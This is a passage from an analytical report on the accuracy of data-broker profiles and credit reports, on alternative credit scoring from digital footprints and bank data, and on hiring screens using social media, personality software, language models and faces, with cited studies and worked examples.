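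Ratings like these can be wrong too. People forget what they bought, guess at their net worth, misread labels or get bored and click through. Some volunteers in the Facebook audit rejected "gadget enthusiast" because they bought gadgets only occasionally, so they were disputing only the strength of their interest. Vague labels are too easy to accept, since nearly everyone will agree that they are somewhat interested in food. And people can judge only the labels they see, so a profile that leaves out everything important can still be rated accurate.

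But faulty answers can't explain the worst results. The average broker's hit rate on men was 42.3%. If its labels had all been correct, more than half of the people in the segment would have had to misstate their gender to Pureprofile. I would put much less weight on the exact percentage for wealth, because people are often unsure of the true figure.

### Segments built from phone location

In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought complaints against two location-data brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. It alleged that Gravy drew virtual boundaries around places and sold lists of people who had attended events connected with medical conditions or places of worship. It also alleged that Mobilewalla built audience segments that included pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

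The FTC's complaints were about privacy and consent, and more accurate data would have made the harm worse. One advertising-fraud researcher told The Record that brokers' data are generally inaccurate but that location data are the "dangerous" exception, citing a Catholic priest whom such data had outed. Even a correct location can lead to a wrong label, though, as when Nadia's phone places her in the hospital where she works.

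Companies other than location brokers also use sensitive labels. The Markup's *From heavy purchasers of pregnancy tests to the depression prone* (2023) reported on a file of 650,000 segments available through the advertising platform Xandr. One man The Markup traced to a segment said the segment misstated his income.

### Errors in ordinary credit reports

The FTC also ran the best-known check of credit reports, published in 2012. With a specialist's help, 1,001 people went through their reports from the three national credit bureaus and disputed anything that looked wrong. About 26% found at least one error that could matter to a lender, and 21% had a report changed as a result. Credit scores changed for 13% of participants, and 5% saw their scores rise enough to move them into a lower-risk band, where loans are usually cheaper. Kaplan and colleagues cite an estimate, based on that 5%, that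 roughly 10 million Americans had an error serious enough to raise their borrowing costs.

People still reported errors in later checks. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 people whose disputes the bureaus had not fully accepted, and about 70% of them still believed their reports contained a mistake. In 2021, 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers for the magazine Consumer Reports found at least one error, most often in personal details such as an address. Nobody verified those errors, and people who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer.

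These figures are shares of people, while the 40% for broker attributes is a share of items, so a fairer comparison counts people in both cases. In the Facebook audit, more than 90% of those with any broker attributes had at least one that was not at all accurate, while 21% of people in the FTC study had a confirmed mistake in a credit report. The gap is large even allowing for the FTC's stricter standard of proof. It is also expected, because a bank reporting a late payment is describing its own customer's account, while a broker is often guessing, sometimes about the wrong member of the household. People can also dispute the contents of a credit report, which allows some errors to be corrected.

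### From an advertising segment to a loan or a job

Lenders that rely on credit reports don't use the segments tested in these audits, so a 40% error rate in advertising attributes doesn't mean that 40% of lenders' facts are wrong. Kaplan and colleagues say that the Experian service they tested isn't used for decisions about credit, housing or jobs. Acxiom's chief privacy officer, Jordan Abbott, called his company's inferences "informed guesses" and told an industry conference he hoped no one would be refused credit or benefits because of wrong ones.

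Errors in marketing data could affect credit applications. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that Experian's identity checks draw on the same data as its marketing service, though they couldn't test this. If so, an applicant whose age is wrong in the file might fail an identity check before any lender had looked at their finances. This would most affect the people with the worst data coverage, who are also more likely to have thin credit files.

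For *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026), researchers filled in online forms as invented customers and then bought the resulting sales leads, the contact records that companies use to find buyers. QuoteWizard, which sells leads to insurance agents, asked for income as a range but passed on only the top of it, so every customer appeared to earn the most their answer allowed. The leads also included height and weight, which the form did not request. An agent might prepare a quote from those numbers.

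A bad segment is much more likely to do damage if its user never finds out that it is bad. A lender with repayment records can test whether a purchased segment predicts default, and one as noisy as the gender labels would get almost no weight in a model. A manager who looks up one applicant gets no such feedback and may believe the profile. The man who sued the people-search site Spokeo feared this, alleging that it had published a false account of his education, wealth and family while he was looking for work.

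## What lenders' data show about scores built from transactions and online behaviour

Researchers with access to lenders' repayment records have found that data from phones, shopping and bank accounts all help predict who will repay. For people with long credit files, bank account data improve these predictions only slightly. The improvement seems to be larger for people with thin files or none, but they are also the hardest to study.

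### What an online furniture shop could see

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, analysed 270,399 orders from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop delivers first and gives customers 14 days to pay, so each order is in effect a short loan, averaging about €320. If a customer ignored three reminders, the shop passed the debt to a collection agency, and the researchers counted it as a default.

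For each order, the shop recorded ten facts without having to ask the customer. Six were the type of device, its operating system, the email provider, how the customer had reached the site, the time of day, and whether the customer had blocked tracking. The other four were whether the email address contained the customer's name, a number or a typing error, and whether the customer typed only in lower case. Berg and colleagues call such traces a digital footprint.

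Berg and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability of default. The ten digital footprint facts alone gave an AUC of 0.696, slightly above the 0.683 for a credit bureau's score. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.736, because they overlap very little (a correlation of about 0.1). In the version published in 2020, they make the slightly weaker claim that the footprint matches the bureau score.

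| What the shop could see | Lower-risk customers (share who defaulted) | Higher-risk customers (share who defaulted) |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop computer (0.74%) | Mobile phone (2.14%) |
| Operating system | Apple's iOS (1.07%) | Android (1.79%) |
| Email provider | T-Online (0.51%) | Yahoo (1.96%) |
| Route to the shop | Link from a partner site, such as a price comparison (0.64%) | Paid advert (1.11%) |
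| Email address | Typed correctly (about 0.9%) | Mistyped (5.09%) |
| For comparison: credit bureau score | Best fifth (0.39%) | Worst fifth (2.12%) |

Berg and colleagues interpret most of these facts as proxies. An iPhone suggests a higher income, as does an email address from T-Online, a German internet provider with relatively affluent customers. They take buying at night, or after clicking an advert, as a sign of weak self-control. Fraud, which accounted for 10% to 15% of defaults, explains part of the pattern. Fraudsters often create email addresses in numbered batches, so a number in the address is a warning sign.

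Even the strongest of these signals is weak evidence about a single customer. About 95% of the people who mistyped their email address paid for their furniture. Android users with a Yahoo address defaulted more often than the tenth of customers with the worst credit scores, but their default rate was still only 4.3%.

A lender that has only bureau scores can't rank people without one. The most important result is that the footprint ranked the 15,591 orders from these people about as well as it ranked everyone else's, with an AUC of 0.688 against 0.683 on orders the researchers held back for testing.

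But these people without a score were a selected group, because the shop had already turned away anyone with a bankruptcy or false details, and anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 10%. Wang (2019), in *Discussion of "On the Rise of FinTechs"*, found the evidence convincing overall but raised minor concerns about sample selection and whether the findings extend to long-term loans. The second concern seems more serious, since paying for a sofa within a few weeks is much easier than repaying a loan over five years. Berg and colleagues partly address it with their finding that the footprint also predicted later changes in people's credit scores.

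### Groceries, phone calls and friends

Lee, Yang and Anderson, in *Using Grocery Data for Credit Decisions*, matched people's supermarket loyalty card records with their credit card repayments. They found that grocery purchases helped predict who would pay on time. For example, people who bought cigarettes were more likely to miss payments. The data helped most with people who had no credit score, and became less useful as the lender built up its own record of how a customer paid.

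Phone records can also stand in for a credit file. Björkegren and Grissen's *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (2020) used call records from a South American phone company that had extended credit to its customers. The fifth of customers their method ranked riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as the fifth it ranked safest. The method worked about as well for people without a financial history.

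In *Judging Borrowers by the Company They Keep* (2013), Lin, Prabhala and Viswanathan studied a US website where individuals lent to each other and members could list friends. Borrowers with friends on the site were more likely to get a loan, paid lower interest and defaulted less often.

A borrower's friends can help a lender estimate her risk of default, because people tend to befriend others like themselves. Suppose a lender estimates Nadia's risk at 8%, but its records are incomplete, so it averages her figure with those of her four friends, which are 3%, 4%, 3% and 2%. The average is 4%, below the lender's 5% cut-off, so it approves her. Then an old schoolmate with a 14% risk adds her as a friend. The average rises to 5.7% and the lender refuses her, although her finances have not changed.

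Nadia could respond by declining the schoolmate's request. *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016) models mathematically what happens when many people do this. In the model, people who want better scores form fewer ties, mostly with people similar to themselves. The scores can then become more accurate, because a person's friends resemble them more closely, but society becomes more fragmented. The threat of exclusion also gives people with poor credit a reason to improve it. The paper is theoretical, so it is not evidence that borrowers have dropped friends in practice.

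Some lenders have tried social data. Fortune (2015) reported that Affirm's criteria included "social media presence". When Affirm described its underwriting in January 2026, it listed a customer's purchase, credit history and past payments to Affirm, along with new data from linked bank accounts.

### How a lender reads a bank account

Once software has sorted the transactions into categories, the lender has to decide which count as income. Zhao and Cochran tried several definitions. The narrowest covered salaries and retirement benefits, a wider one added irregular receipts such as tax refunds, and the widest counted all money coming in. They widened the definition of spending in the same way, starting with loan payments and rent, then adding utilities and insurance, then cheques and card payments, and finally everything. The narrow definitions were highly predictive but covered few transactions,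 while the wide ones covered most but mixed different kinds.

To find overdrafts and bounced payments, Zhao and Cochran searched the banks' transaction descriptions for phrases such as "NSF fee" (non-sufficient funds). Some banks try a bounced cheque several times and charge for each attempt, so the researchers counted the days with a fee rather than the number of fees. Otherwise, a customer of one of these banks would look riskier than someone with the same finances elsewhere.

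From this, they calculated measures over periods of 30 to 365 days, such as how many months of spending the balance would cover. Their simpler models used only 10 to 20 of these measures, mostly covering low or negative balances, income stability, balance trends, recent outgoing payments, and debt relative to income.

These rules suit someone with a monthly salary. Suppose a self-employed carpenter gets one large payment each quarter and smaller ones in between, receiving $9,000, $600, $500, $8,500, $400 and $700 over six months. The average is about $3,280 a month, but the median, which Zhao and Cochran used as a proxy for income, is only $650. If the carpenter spends a steady $2,800 a month, the ratio of spending to income is 4.3, which makes the carpenter appear to spend far more than they earn. A rule that looks for weekly, fortnightly or monthly payments would find no regular income.

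Other measures would correct some of this. The total received over a year would be accurate, and a model fitted to enough self-employed borrowers could learn to rely on it. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) gives an optimistic example, also hypothetical, in which AI detects that a self-employed worker keeps a reserve and spends less in quiet months. Whether real models can do this probably depends on how many such people were in their training data.

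Joint accounts can make applicants look more or less creditworthy than they are. If a couple's wages of $3,000 and $3,500 go into one account, each partner can appear to earn $6,500 when applying alone. If one partner's gym payment bounces, the other also has an overdraft on their record. Zhao and Cochran removed people whose records they couldn't match cleanly, for instance because they held a loan jointly, so their results may be less reliable for couples who share their finances.

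### How much bank data improve a credit score

Zhao and Cochran used repayment data on people who opened a new loan or card between April 2018 and March 2019. They compared models with and without bank data, using both logistic regression and machine learning, which can capture more complicated patterns. They tested the models on three months of new accounts that they had not used to fit them.

| Model | AUC | Share approved with a 3% cut-off |
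|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit file only | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, credit file and bank data | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Machine learning, credit file only | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Machine learning, credit file and bank data | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Bank data added about five approvals per 1,000 people, whether the scores came from logistic regression or machine learning. Switching from logistic regression to machine learning added 25 per 1,000 without any new data. At higher cut-offs, where lenders accept more risk, bank data sometimes lowered the total number of approvals, but they also reduced approvals of people who later defaulted.

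These gains are smaller than the enthusiasm for bank data would suggest, perhaps partly because of the sample. Most people in it had good credit scores and above-average incomes, and Zhao and Cochran excluded the few who had no score. They believe bank data would have helped more if the sample had included more people with little credit history, but they can't show it.

They also had to leave out 43% of the people in their original data, nearly all because the bank records were of poor quality or lacked six months of history from a main current account. Some of these people had probably linked only a secondary account. But people who live mainly on cash would also fail this test, and cash-flow underwriting can't do much for them. JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, two large lenders, paid for the study.

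Bank data helped more where predictions were weaker without it. *Sharpening the Focus* (Howell, 2025), also for FinRegLab, studied small-business loans from two online lenders. According to FinRegLab, adding bank data raised a machine learning model's AUC from 0.652 to 0.663, with particularly large gains for owners with low credit scores whose businesses were under five years old. Deposits and balances were the most useful measures. Two of the funders, Visa and the data aggregator Plaid, have a commercial interest in lenders adopting such data.

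Banks that lend to their own customers may gain much more. Berg and colleagues cite a study of a large German bank, where adding all the bank's own information to a bureau score raised the AUC by 8.8 percentage points, and another of 296 German savings banks, where it rose by 11.9 points. But the banks' information included income, age and credit history as well as account data, so these studies don't show how much of the gain came from transactions.

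### Why thin files are noisy

The strongest argument for using new data comes from research on the weaknesses of existing credit scores. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) showed that widely used credit scores are less precise for historically under-served groups in the United States. A score can be right about a group's average risk but bad at separating its safe members from its risky ones, and that alone can lead lenders to turn down safe borrowers.

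Suppose two groups in which half the people have a 2% risk of default and half have a 10% risk. The lender refuses anyone whose expected risk is above 5%. People in the first group have long credit files, and the score puts 90% of them in the correct half. Those it marks as safe have an average risk of 2.8%, so the lender approves them. People in the second group have thin files, and the score puts only 60% of them in the correct half. Those it marks as safe have an average risk of 5.2%, so the lender refuses the whole group, although half its members have a risk of only 2%. If better data let the score place 70% of the second group correctly, the average risk among those marked safe would fall to 4.4%, and seven in ten of the group's safe members would get a loan.

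Noise can also increase approvals. With a 7% cut-off, the lender would approve everyone in the second group, including the people with a 10% risk, some of whom would end up with debts they can't repay.

Blattner and Nelson then tested whether the scoring formula or the data was at fault. They built models tuned to minority and low-income borrowers, but the scores were still less accurate for those groups, as Andrews reports for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. So most of the noise comes from the credit files. A person with one card and no mortgage gives lenders little information, so a single late payment years ago can lower their score disproportionately, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

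Finally, they estimated a model of how US mortgage lenders make decisions and simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for everyone. The gaps in approval rates and in misallocated credit shrank by about half. This result depends on how well the model represents lenders, but it is still a good reason to think that a better formula for the same files won't be enough. A later version of the study found that machine learning had relatively little effect on access to credit, because it couldn't supply the information missing from the files.

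Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, argue that US enforcement of fair-lending law pays too little attention to such differences in accuracy. Their point also applies to new data. If bank records describe salaried people better than they describe carpenters or people who use cash, adding them could reduce the noise for the first group but not for the second.

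### Bank-data scores in 2026

Companies report much larger gains than those in the FinRegLab studies. According to PYMNTS, Plaid says that its LendScore, which is built from bank data, improves predictive performance by 25% over traditional credit data alone. Such a percentage depends heavily on the measure. Many lenders use the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one. An increase in AUC from 0.60 to 0.625 is a 4% improvement, but it raises the Gini coefficient from 0.20 to 0.25, a 25% improvement. By the same measure, bank data improved Zhao and Cochran's logistic regression by 0.8%.

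In January 2026, Affirm announced that its models had begun to use balances and cash-flow trends from customers' linked bank accounts. The new model it began using in September is a transformer, the type of model behind today's language models, according to PYMNTS. It learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history.

PYMNTS's *Affirm Bets on Where Borrowers Are Headed* (2026) explains the idea with two people who have missed the same number of payments. The first had a bad year but has paid on time ever since, and the second has just started to miss payments. A conventional score can be the same for both, while a model that processes events in order can distinguish them. This is a plausible improvement and should help people recovering from a crisis, but a reliable payer who misses two bills during a hospital stay looks the same as someone whose trouble is just starting.

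Affirm says the model approves people whom its earlier models would have declined. Even if Affirm published the number of extra approvals, that would be weak evidence that the model is better, since any lender can approve more people by accepting more risk. A proper test would compare how many people the old and new models approve at the same default rate.

In *Affirm's underwriting approach and advantage*, Michalek (2025), the company's president, wrote that Affirm's delinquency rates were three to four times lower than those of credit cards. An article from CUNY's journalism school (CUNY, 2025) gives a much smaller gap, with about 3% of credit card loans and 2.4% of Affirm loans 30 days late in early 2025. Michalek and CUNY were probably measuring different things, because Michalek used data from the New York Fed and CUNY used another Federal Reserve figure.

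FICO has developed scores that include "buy now, pay later" loans like Affirm's. It trained them with Affirm on more than 500,000 borrowers and found that people with five or more such loans typically saw their scores rise or stay the same (Fortune, 2025). Those people had already passed at least five of the lender's credit checks, so they are likely to repay more reliably than the average applicant.

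FinRegLab's newest publication in this area, a 2026 report on how banks manage machine learning models for lending, has no new accuracy figures. The report came out of discussions with several banks, according to FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Underwriting Models & Cash-Flow Data*.

Economists are also studying how better screening changes the credit market as a whole, most recently in *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2026). *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023) models competition between lenders and finds that letting borrowers choose whether to share their bank data can leave all of them worse off, because lenders draw conclusions about anyone who declines.

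### The case for and against these scores

The main benefit of these scores would be loans for people whom credit files describe badly. The Federal Reserve article calls one such group "invisible primes", borrowers with low scores and short histories who are nevertheless unlikely to default. Scores built from the German shop's, the supermarket's and the phone company's data all ranked people without a credit file fairly well by risk. But these studies measured ranking, not whether people without a file were approved at a price they could afford. Blattner suggests that lenders test this directly by lending to some people with low scores and seeing who repays, as some fintech firms already do. This is probably the best method available, though it will damage the credit of borrowers who default.

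The objection that these scores use proxies for class is hard to dispute, because Berg and colleagues attribute the predictive value of an iPhone or a T-Online address largely to income. A lender may reasonably want to know an applicant's income, but it could ask or check the wages paid into a bank account. If it infers income from the phone instead, a well-paid person with a cheap Android phone can get a worse score than their income justifies.

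Race is a more serious concern, since US law forbids lenders to consider it. Berke and colleagues' results with Amazon purchases show that the risk exists, but not that lenders' scores have this effect. In Zhao and Cochran's study, the new models predicted better for every racial and ethnic group, though some people were in the wrong group because the credit bureau had inferred their race. Research on machine learning with traditional credit data is divided. According to Zhao and Cochran, a 2022 study found that machine learning widened gaps between some groups, while a 2024 study found that it substantially increased access to credit.

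People may also resent being judged by what others did. Every score does this to some extent, but traditional scores give people more chance to improve their position. Someone with a late payment on file can start paying on time, but an Android user can't change how often other Android users default.

Borrowers could buy a different phone to improve their scores, and Berg and colleagues expect some to respond in that way if lenders commonly use digital footprints. A new iPhone is expensive, but a new email address is free. Customers with their own name in their email address were about 30% less likely to default. If that became widely known, careless payers would adopt such addresses too, and the addresses would become less useful for predicting default. Berg and colleagues are more worried that people would become afraid to express their personality online and would constantly think about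 the traces they leave. Like the argument about dropping friends, this prediction has not yet been tested on real borrowers.

Scoring based on bank data gives borrowers a more useful incentive. To look better on cash-flow measures, a borrower has to avoid overdrafts and keep some money in reserve, and both make it easier to repay a loan. But the lender also sees everything else in the account. Personify says that asking for bank data has put off few applicants, but people who need a loan are not in a strong position to refuse.

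## What hiring studies show about social media profiles and credit records

A lender finds out within a year or two who repaid, but an employer who rejects an applicant over a Facebook post rarely learns whether that was a mistake. Researchers have therefore tested these hiring methods themselves. They found that recruiters' judgements of Facebook profiles did not predict who would do well at work, and that two commercial tools often ranked the same people differently depending on which document they were given. Credit records probably do contain some useful information for employers, and Black job seekers seem to have been worse off when US states restricted the use of these records in hiring.

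### Recruiters' ratings and later job performance

Some employers are confident that they can judge character from a profile. One said that running competitive races shows how ambitious a person is. *Social Media for Selection?* (Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues, 2016) tested such judgements. The researchers recruited 416 students at a US university who were about to look for work, and saved their Facebook pages. Then 86 recruiters, most of whom hired for a living, each rated about five students on their suitability as applicants and on ten qualities, such as work ethic and intelligence, using only the Facebook pages and no CVs. About a year later, the researchers obtained performance ratings for 142 of the graduates from their supervisors.

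The table compares the recruiters' ratings with other measures of the same graduates. The last column shows how often each measure would identify the better performer of two people, estimated with the formula for hit rates.

| Measure | Correlation with overall performance | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in their own abilities (questionnaire) | 0.31 | 60% |
| Extraversion (questionnaire) | 0.25 | 58% |
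| Cognitive ability (college admission test) | 0.23 | 57% |
| Recruiters' rating of suitability from Facebook | -0.08 | 47% |
| Recruiters' average rating of ten qualities from Facebook | -0.14 | 46% |

Neither Facebook result differs reliably from zero. For suitability, the margin of error runs from -0.25 to 0.09, and even 0.09 would mean picking the better of two people only 53% of the time. Adding the Facebook ratings to the other measures also didn't significantly improve the predictions.

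The study's design has two weaknesses. The recruiters and supervisors worked for different organisations, so the recruiters were judging general suitability rather than fitness for a particular job. The supervisors gave nearly everyone high marks, which makes performance harder to predict. The questionnaires and the admission test still predicted it. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also had a second recruiter rate 90 of the students. The reliability of the suitability ratings was only 0.23, so the recruiters disagreed too much about the same pages for all of them to be judging the applicants' character accurately.

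These results are compatible with the evidence that Facebook activity reveals personality, because the correlations between Likes and personality and between personality and job performance are both weak. Likes correlate with personality scores at about 0.34, and extraversion correlated with these graduates' performance at 0.25. If Likes were related to performance only through extraversion, their correlation with performance would be about 0.09 (0.34 × 0.25).

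### What recruiters see and how they react

Facebook pages contain a lot of information that employers aren't supposed to use, and much less that would help them. *What's on job seekers' social media sites?* (Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2020) examined the public pages of 266 American job seekers with an average age of 41. Every page showed the person's gender and race or ethnicity. Well over half showed marital status and sexual orientation, 41% showed religion, and 7% showed a disability or major illness. Only 41% mentioned work experience and 5% mentioned work-related training or skills, which employers would normally find on a CV. About half contained swearing.

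The researchers then examined the pages of 140 students from the earlier study to find out what had influenced the recruiters' ratings. On a five-point scale, women scored an average of 0.41 points higher than men, and people in a relationship scored 0.54 points higher than single people. Students whose pages mentioned their religious beliefs scored 0.37 points lower. Ratings were higher for pages with good writing and evidence of training, and lower for pages with swearing, drinking, drugs or sexual content. Pages with violent content scored about a full point lower. Volunteering and sport made no difference. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a recruiter marked anyone down for being single, but they suggest that recruiters react more to unflattering content than to evidence of activities such as volunteering and sport.

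Recruiters' ratings may also vary by race. In the full sample of 416, recruiters gave Black and White students almost the same average score for the ten qualities (3.09 and 3.13) but rated White students higher for suitability (3.64 against 3.30). The gap for Hispanic students was similar. The sample included only 29 Black and 45 Hispanic students, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. Under US law, an employer whose selection method disadvantages a racial group may have to show that the method predicts performance, and these ratings did not predict it.

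Interviews predict performance better when interviewers follow a fixed structure, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether structure would also help recruiters who assess Facebook pages. They had 18 new recruiters rate 81 of the graduates however they liked. Another 42 recruiters took a 20-minute course, spent 15 minutes on each page, and rated five qualities on scales that came with examples of good and bad behaviour. Two trained recruiters rated each graduate, and the researchers averaged their scores.

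The structure didn't help. Ratings correlated with performance of core tasks at 0.07 for untrained recruiters and -0.06 for trained ones. The trained recruiters' five ratings of each person mostly rose and fell together, so the recruiters were probably still recording one general impression. With 81 people, the study could have missed a small benefit. Zhang and colleagues think the ratings may have failed partly because the pages contain little relevant to many jobs, though they suggest machine learning might do better than recruiters.

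These two papers rely on the same graduates and supervisors, so they provide less evidence than two independent studies would. Results from Facebook also don't generalize well to LinkedIn, where people write about their jobs. About two in three recruiters report screening candidates on social media, but Mönke, Roulin and colleagues (2024) still describe the evidence as "initial" in *Validity of Social Media Assessments in Personnel Selection*.

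### Invented applicants with different Facebook profiles

To see how employers behave when they don't know they are being studied, Acquisti and Fong (2016), in *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, sent applications from four invented men to more than 4,000 US employers in 2013. Each employer received one application, mostly for a technical, managerial or analytical job. The men had equivalent CVs, the same photograph and the same LinkedIn details, but their Facebook profiles presented one as Christian, one as Muslim, one as gay and one as straight.

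The CVs didn't mention any of this or link to the profiles, so an employer could learn it only by searching for the applicant's name. Acquisti and Fong gave the Christian and Muslim candidates the same first name, Adam, and similar invented surnames, and checked with 496 people that the names alone did not suggest a religion. They copied interests and quotations from real users at the same college to make the profiles realistic. They estimated from Google searches for the names and visits to the LinkedIn pages that at least 10% of employers, and probably about 29%, searched for the candidate.

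| Share of employers who offered an interview | Christian | Muslim | Straight | Gay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 12.6% | 11.0% | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| Ten most Republican states | 17.3% | 2.3% | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Ten most Democratic states | 11.6% | 11.7% | 11.2% | 11.7% |

In *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, employers treated the gay and straight candidates almost identically everywhere. The national gap between the Christian and Muslim candidates could easily be due to chance, but the published version reports significant bias against the Muslim candidate in Republican areas.

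That regional result is based on very few employers. The percentages for the Republican states come from interview offers by 9 of 52 employers for the Christian candidate and 1 of 44 for the Muslim one. If three more employers had offered the Muslim candidate an interview, the rate would have been 9%. Republican counties showed a similar gap, 22.6% against 6.3%, but many of the same employers are in both comparisons.

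The gap is also surprisingly wide if most employers never looked at the profiles. Acquisti and Fong calculate that if 30% of employers searched, those who did would have had to call back the Christian candidate about 52% of the time and the Muslim candidate 2% of the time to produce this gap. Among the employers nationwide whom they could identify as having searched, the figures were 55% and 32%. So either more employers searched in the Republican states, or the true gap there is smaller than measured.

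The researchers randomly assigned candidates to employers, so differences in how employers treated the candidates come from the profiles or from chance. But they could not randomly assign political leanings, so their university, Carnegie Mellon, notes that the regional pattern is only a correlation.

All the harm in this experiment came from information that was true of the fictional applicants. Someone can lose an interview because of an accurate profile if it reveals a fact that the employer should not consider. Acquisti and Fong point out that hiding the profile also has drawbacks, because employers may assume an applicant with little online presence has something to hide, and the applicant loses the chance to show professional strengths.

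### Personality scores from CVs, LinkedIn and Twitter

Some employers pay for software that infers candidates' personalities. Humantic AI and Crystal do this from CVs or LinkedIn profiles, and Humantic AI also accepts Twitter accounts. Both can rank applicants by how closely they match an ideal candidate. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) bought subscriptions to both and ran the profiles of 94 graduate students through them.

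The researchers tested stability, meaning whether a person's scores stay roughly the same when something irrelevant changes. The software scored each student twice with one thing altered, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the students on each trait. Psychologists who design tests recommend a correlation of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for decisions about individuals. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the traits.

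| What changed between the two scores | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but the CV was scored again a month later | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| File format of the CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| CV or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | -0.31 to 0.30 (27 people) |
| LinkedIn link added to the CV | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile scored again 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

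When Crystal received students' CVs as PDFs instead of plain text, some students' "steadiness" scores doubled, from about 30 to about 60, and others' halved. Switching between a CV and a LinkedIn profile changed scores much more. The correlation between dominance scores from the two sources was 0.23, so they would agree on which of two applicants is more dominant a little under six times in ten. Yet both products let employers rank applicants in the same list when some scores come from CVs and others from LinkedIn.

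Some of the changes over several months may be legitimate because people update their profiles, but the effect of adding a link is harder to defend. When a CV contained a LinkedIn address, Humantic AI appeared to ignore the CV and score the LinkedIn profile. It also stored the association between that profile and any email address on the CV, so when the researchers later submitted documents containing only the email address, they got the same personality result. In one case, it tied a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference. When the researchers submitted a linked CV containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial", the personality scores from the LinkedIn profile changed too.

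Humantic AI advertised accuracy of 80% to 100% and Crystal advertised 80%, but neither explained how it had measured accuracy. Both used a personality test called DiSC, whose publisher doesn't recommend it for screening job applicants.

Rhea and colleagues did not measure whether the scores predict performance, but a score that depends on the file format can't be a good measure of personality. A stable score could still be a poor measure. The students all studied technical subjects at one university, the audit ended in September 2021, and either company may have improved its product since.

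### Language models as screeners

Employers can now use a general language model to score candidates without buying a specialised tool. Researchers usually audit these models with invented candidates who differ in one respect. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on made-up freelancer profiles. It found that the model's logic was mostly sensible, but that the model penalised minority candidates more heavily when they also had a weaker reputation or only some of the required skills. A test that compared only the strongest candidates would not have shown this difference.

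Adding a photograph to a CV can increase demographic bias in a model's scores. *PopResume* (2026) attached synthetic profile photos to CVs and had models that can process images score them with and without the photo. In 8 of 20 comparisons, the photo noticeably increased the direct effect of the person's demographic group on the score, meaning the effect that does not come through qualifications. Employers who have a model read LinkedIn pages probably face the same risk, because most of those pages include a photo.

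*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several general-purpose language models with one built for hiring and found significant demographic biases in the general-purpose ones. The comparison appears to come from Eightfold, which sells hiring software, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Even very large audits of this kind cannot answer the employer's main question, whether high scores go to people who do the job well, because the candidates are invented and never start work. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), models scored 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job adverts. The candidates in each pair differed only in having a typically Black or a typically White name, so the design isolates the effect of the name. Researchers have begun to study validity and readiness for use directly in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*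 (2026) and *Can AI Judge You?* (2026).

### Personality from a photograph

Judgements can also be based on the photograph alone. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2026), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues used AI to infer the Big Five personality traits from the faces of 96,000 MBA graduates with LinkedIn data. The inferred traits predicted careers about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did, and were only weakly related to test scores. The outcomes listed in their 2025 draft are business school rank, pay, seniority, industry, job changes and promotion.

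Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* gives the researchers' reasons for thinking a face could be informative. Genes and hormones may affect both face shape and personality, and people may grow into the character that others see in them.

Some of the result may simply reflect employers' preference for people who look confident. If employers have this preference, such people will earn more whether or not they are confident, and a model can predict pay from faces without measuring personality. An employer who adopted the model would then be copying other employers' prejudices. Data on pay and promotion can't separate the effect of personality from the effect of appearance, because the people who decide them have seen the employee's face. A fairer test would use an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, such as the number of faults a programmer leaves in their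 code.

*Knowing You at First Glance* (2026), which presents a newer face model, states that the model's output reflects how other people perceive a face, not the person's real personality, and that nobody should use it for high-stakes decisions. Guenzel and colleagues warn about statistical discrimination, or judging individuals by the average of a group, and note that companies increasingly use such tools to screen people.

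### Why employers check credit records

Employers check applicants' credit records mainly because they fear theft and because they believe that people who pay their bills are also reliable at work. US states that restrict these checks typically exempt jobs in which a worker could easily embezzle money, commit fraud or steal from customers.

Corbae and Glover, in *Employer Credit Checks*, built an economic model around the second reason. In it, some hidden characteristic makes workers both more productive and more likely to repay, so it is rational for employers to prefer applicants with good credit. But an unemployed worker with bad credit then struggles to find a job, and she can't repair her credit without one. In the model, the lasting loss of wages after a default is equivalent to 2.3% a month over ten years. Corbae and Glover assume the link between productivity and repayment, so their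 results can't prove that it exists.

Few studies directly test whether credit records predict job performance. Most of the useful evidence is indirect and comes from what happened after several states restricted employers' use of credit checks.

### What happened when states banned the checks

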